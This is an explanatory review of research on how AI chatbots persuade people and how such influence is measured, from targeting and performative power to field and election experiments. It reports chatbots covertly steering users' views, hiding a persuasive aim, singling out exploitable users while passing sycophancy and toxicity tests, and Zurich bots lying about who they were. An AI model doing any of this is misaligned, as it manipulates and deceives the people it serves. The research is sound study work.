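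The targeting result still suggests that an average can hide a large effect on a few users. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of some harmful choice from 40 to 90 per cent among 2 per cent of its users and affects nobody else, so that its average effect is 1 percentage point. An evaluator would need about 38,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 41 per cent. If the evaluator could recruit only susceptible users, a few dozen people would be enough. Standard tests may also fail to reveal the problem. After training with 2 per cent exploitable users, the chatbot in the targeting study scored the same as before on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

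An evaluator can look for such targeting by giving the model two user descriptions that differ only in character traits. Williams and colleagues did this to illustrate their result, and the same model gave the two users very different advice. This test needs no human participants, but it measures how the model treats people, not how much it influences them. It can detect targeting only if the evaluator varies a trait that the model has learned to use.

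### Learning what people do and steering them

Companies that run recommendation systems can profit from both prediction and influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to measure the influence. Suppose z is what a person does now and z_f is what they would do if the company took action f, such as changing its algorithm. Then

performative power = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average distance between z and z_f

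Performative power is the most that a company could change people's behaviour on average. *Performative Prediction* (2023) illustrates this with a traffic forecasting service, whose performative power depends on how much it can alter traffic patterns by changing its published forecasts.

The definition generalises the average treatment effect, but it covers what a company could do, whether or not the company has done it, and counts movement in any direction. If an algorithm raises half of its users' ratings by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 10, the average treatment effect is zero but the average distance is 10 points. A trial cannot measure that distance directly, because that requires both outcomes for the same person. But the distance is never smaller than the size of the average effect, so a trial of any one action gives a minimum for performative power.

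An action can be a system that treats each user differently, so the definition of performative power includes whatever a company gains by effect targeting. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopoly has the most of this power when it can personalise its decisions. Competition reduces it, and two companies offering perfect substitutes can have none. The model concerns people who change their behaviour to get better treatment from an algorithm, so it is only loosely relevant to persuasion.

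Hardt and colleagues also separate learning from steering. A company that wants accurate forecasts can learn what people already do, or it can steer them towards doing what it forecast. Its total error is

error after release = error if people had not responded + change in error because they did

Suppose 40 per cent of residents reject a claim and a chatbot forecasts a 90 per cent chance of rejection for everyone. If it left people alone, its Brier score would be 0.49, worse than the 0.24 scored by a forecaster who gave everyone a 40 per cent chance. But if the chatbot then persuades people until 90 per cent reject the claim, its score falls to 0.09, and it becomes the better forecaster without gaining any information about the residents.

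Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people, so a company that can barely influence them can do little better than learn from existing data. When its influence is large, rewarding it for accuracy also rewards it for steering. The same applies to training a chatbot to make accurate forecasts about people it talks to. Scoring the chatbot only on forecasts about people it never contacts, directly or indirectly, would remove that incentive.

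## How much of the measured influence appears in ordinary use?

A randomised trial measures the effect of the exposure that researchers assign. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot that argues for one side. The estimate may be correct for that conversation and still far exceed the chatbot's effect on the public, because few people choose to debate a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research in this field examines attitude change under "enforced exposure".

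To change public opinion, a message has to reach people and then convince them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps "receive" and "accept". A typical survey experiment measures acceptance among people the researchers have paid for their attention.

### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) measured both steps together in a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions.

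| Condition | Effect on attitudes | Effect on a two-way policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | Baseline | Baseline |
| Chatbot that secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| Unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

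One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments (0.36 versus 0.034). The hidden arguments may have been weak, or the policy may have come up for only a few users. If it came up for about one user in eleven, the hidden arguments could have moved those users as much as the open conversation did and still produced about the same average (0.36 / 11 ≈ 0.033). The study's abstract does not report how often the topic arose. Either way, this chatbot barely shifted its users' opinions on this policy, but if few users discussed it, the chatbot might have much more effect on a subject that people raise every week.

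The measured stealth effect may also differ from the true one by chance. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis ignored people's earlier views, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier views would narrow it. Even the upper end of the interval is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

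The open conversation came last, which may have made its effect look larger. If the final survey followed soon afterwards, it measured the effect near its peak. In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* found that about 57 per cent remained after five weeks. Fading at those rates would reduce the open conversation's effect from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.20, which is still four to six times the stealth effect.

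Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good argument about open persuasion, but the evidence on hidden persuasion is narrower because the chatbot covered one policy and waited for the topic to arise. A chatbot that kept raising the topic itself might have had a larger effect or driven people away.

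### Effects on voters

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns in a 2025 *Nature* study. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot in August and September 2024, which was randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points.

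The journal also published the referees' reports on the manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee suspected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot are unusually open to new arguments, and expected distraction and cynicism to weaken the effect in a real campaign. This objection limits whom the result applies to, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two chatbots, because people agreed to take part before they were randomly assigned to one. The referee noted that the researchers had already acknowledged the difficulty of getting people to opt in.

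The referees also questioned what a shift of a few points means. One pointed out that the study had not measured any behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Another wrote that a voter who is completely on one side gives up little by conceding 2 points, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The average shift doesn't show this. Among 100 Trump voters, an average shift of about 3.9 points on a scale of support for Harris could mean that everyone moved from 5 to 8.9 and nobody changed sides, or that four people switched sides by moving from 0 to 98 while the rest didn't move. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. An outside researcher, Argyle, told the magazine that a chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate.

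Lin and colleagues took their advert figures from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen and colleagues, who compared frontier models with campaign adverts in 2026, tested both on the same population for at least one issue. They randomly assigned Americans to chat with an AI, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or watch an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the advert raised it by 13.5.

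The second issue was a $15 minimum wage. The chatbots argued against it and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated the advert's effect at 5.9 points by reweighting an earlier study's results to match their own participants. This makes the second comparison less reliable than the first.

In both comparisons, the researchers had secured everyone's attention. Outside a survey, an advert can play before a video that someone wants to watch, while a chatbot needs a person to write back. The typical participant in this experiment typed 68 words over seven turns. An advert would persuade more people in total than the chatbot if it reached more than 1.5 times as many people, based on the tuition figures, or 2.3 times as many, based on the minimum wage figures.

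Chatbots look better on cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate from the framework study that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. But a low cost doesn't help a campaign that runs out of people willing to talk, and PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that traditional methods are still easier to scale up.

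### From beliefs to actions

Most of these studies measured people's stated opinions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured their actions. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Some talked to a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The petitions covered causes such as electoral reform and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates.

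The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief changed more than willingness to post did. A change in belief can therefore overstate or understate the change in what people do.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few points the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiments could have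 missed a fairly strong relationship.

Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it increased signing the least of any strategy, by 16.2 points. A model that could combine all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. Facts may help people make up their minds without giving them a reason to act immediately.

In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. This complicates the distinction between prediction and influence. Suppose a chatbot finds 1,000 people who already agree with a petition and persuades 200 of them who wouldn't otherwise have signed to do so. An evaluator who asked only about beliefs would find no change and conclude that the chatbot had merely predicted who agreed, missing the 200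 signatures it caused. Finding people who already agree may be an efficient way to produce action.

These participants were paid to listen, and so were those in the experiment where AI raised about three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. Signing a petition is also easier than changing one's diet or getting vaccinated. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of influence may be getting people to engage at all.

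### How many people would have the conversation?

Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, gives a lower figure from another setting, where 73 of 8,000 people (0.9 per cent) were willing to talk politics with an AI.

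If a message has no effect on people who ignore it, then

effect on everyone contacted = share who have the conversation × average effect on those who have it

Suppose a campaign texts 500,000 voters and 1.7 per cent of them, or 8,500, reply. If the conversation moves them by 21 percentage points, as Kalla's open conversation did, about 1,800 people change their position. The average effect across everyone contacted is 0.36 points, nearly 60 times smaller than the effect per conversation. If 40 per cent of that effect lasts until an election a month later, 0.14 points remain, or about 700 people. If only 15 per cent of those who reply stay long enough to hear the argument, the initial effect falls to 0.05 points.

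The calculation assumes that people who answer a campaign's text are as persuadable as people paid to take a survey. They might be less persuadable if most of them are loyal supporters or opponents who want to argue. A campaign could check by randomly assigning each person who replies to either the persuasive chatbot or a neutral one.

Kalla's 1-point stealth effect is already an average over everyone assigned to that chatbot, whether or not the policy ever came up, so it should not be multiplied by a participation rate. It is larger than the 0.36 points from the texting campaign. In an assistant with 10 million users, a 1-point shift would be 100,000 people. Stealth persuasion could therefore affect more people than methods with larger effects in trials, provided someone controls an assistant that people already use.

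### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli argues that success in experiments has not translated into influence in the world. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

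The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Polls miss for many reasons, and a swing of a third of a point would be undetectable given a 4-point error. AI-generated adverts also differ from conversations with a chatbot. The midterms still count against an enormous effect that any campaign could buy. The reply rate is better evidence for Tadepalli's case because it directly measures the step that survey experiments skip.

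Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. Linch's best guess is that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what large groups pay attention to, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments.

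Linch also argues that experiments might understate what AI can do, because an experiment that forbids lying can't measure the influence of a persuader who lies. OpenAI's paid graders placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the r/ChangeMyView forum. In the University of Zurich's secret experiment on the forum itself, the chatbots reached the 98th percentile, but they also lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles aren't comparable, because the first is based on graders' scores and the second on deltas, which forum users award to replies that change their minds. Linch's general point is still reasonable.

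The argument that effects will grow depends on assistants gaining people's trust and regular attention. Simon thinks winning attention is harder than persuading, but an assistant that someone consults every day already has it. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of political information. In its audit, 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, first with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then with it off. This kind of audit can show whether answers differ between users, but not whether they change anyone's vote.

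Chen and colleagues worry that if people come to treat AI agents as authorities on politics, whoever gains control of those agents could run mass persuasion campaigns. 虎嗅网 similarly argues that if a company's AI becomes the main route to search, shopping and political news, small effects could add up to great power because the same system reaches so many people so often. It adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media. Tadepalli leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends, so the evidence from the midterms doesn't bear on this worry.

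AI may be more likely to influence people through advice on everyday decisions than through political argument. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. The researchers also assigned these conversations, but people have their own reasons to ask an assistant about money.

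Researchers could test whether hidden influence grows when a topic comes up often by repeating Kalla's experiment with a common subject, such as saving. An assistant could secretly favour one of two equally good savings accounts whenever someone asked about saving. The researchers would count how often people asked and compare the accounts they opened with those opened by people whose assistant favoured neither.
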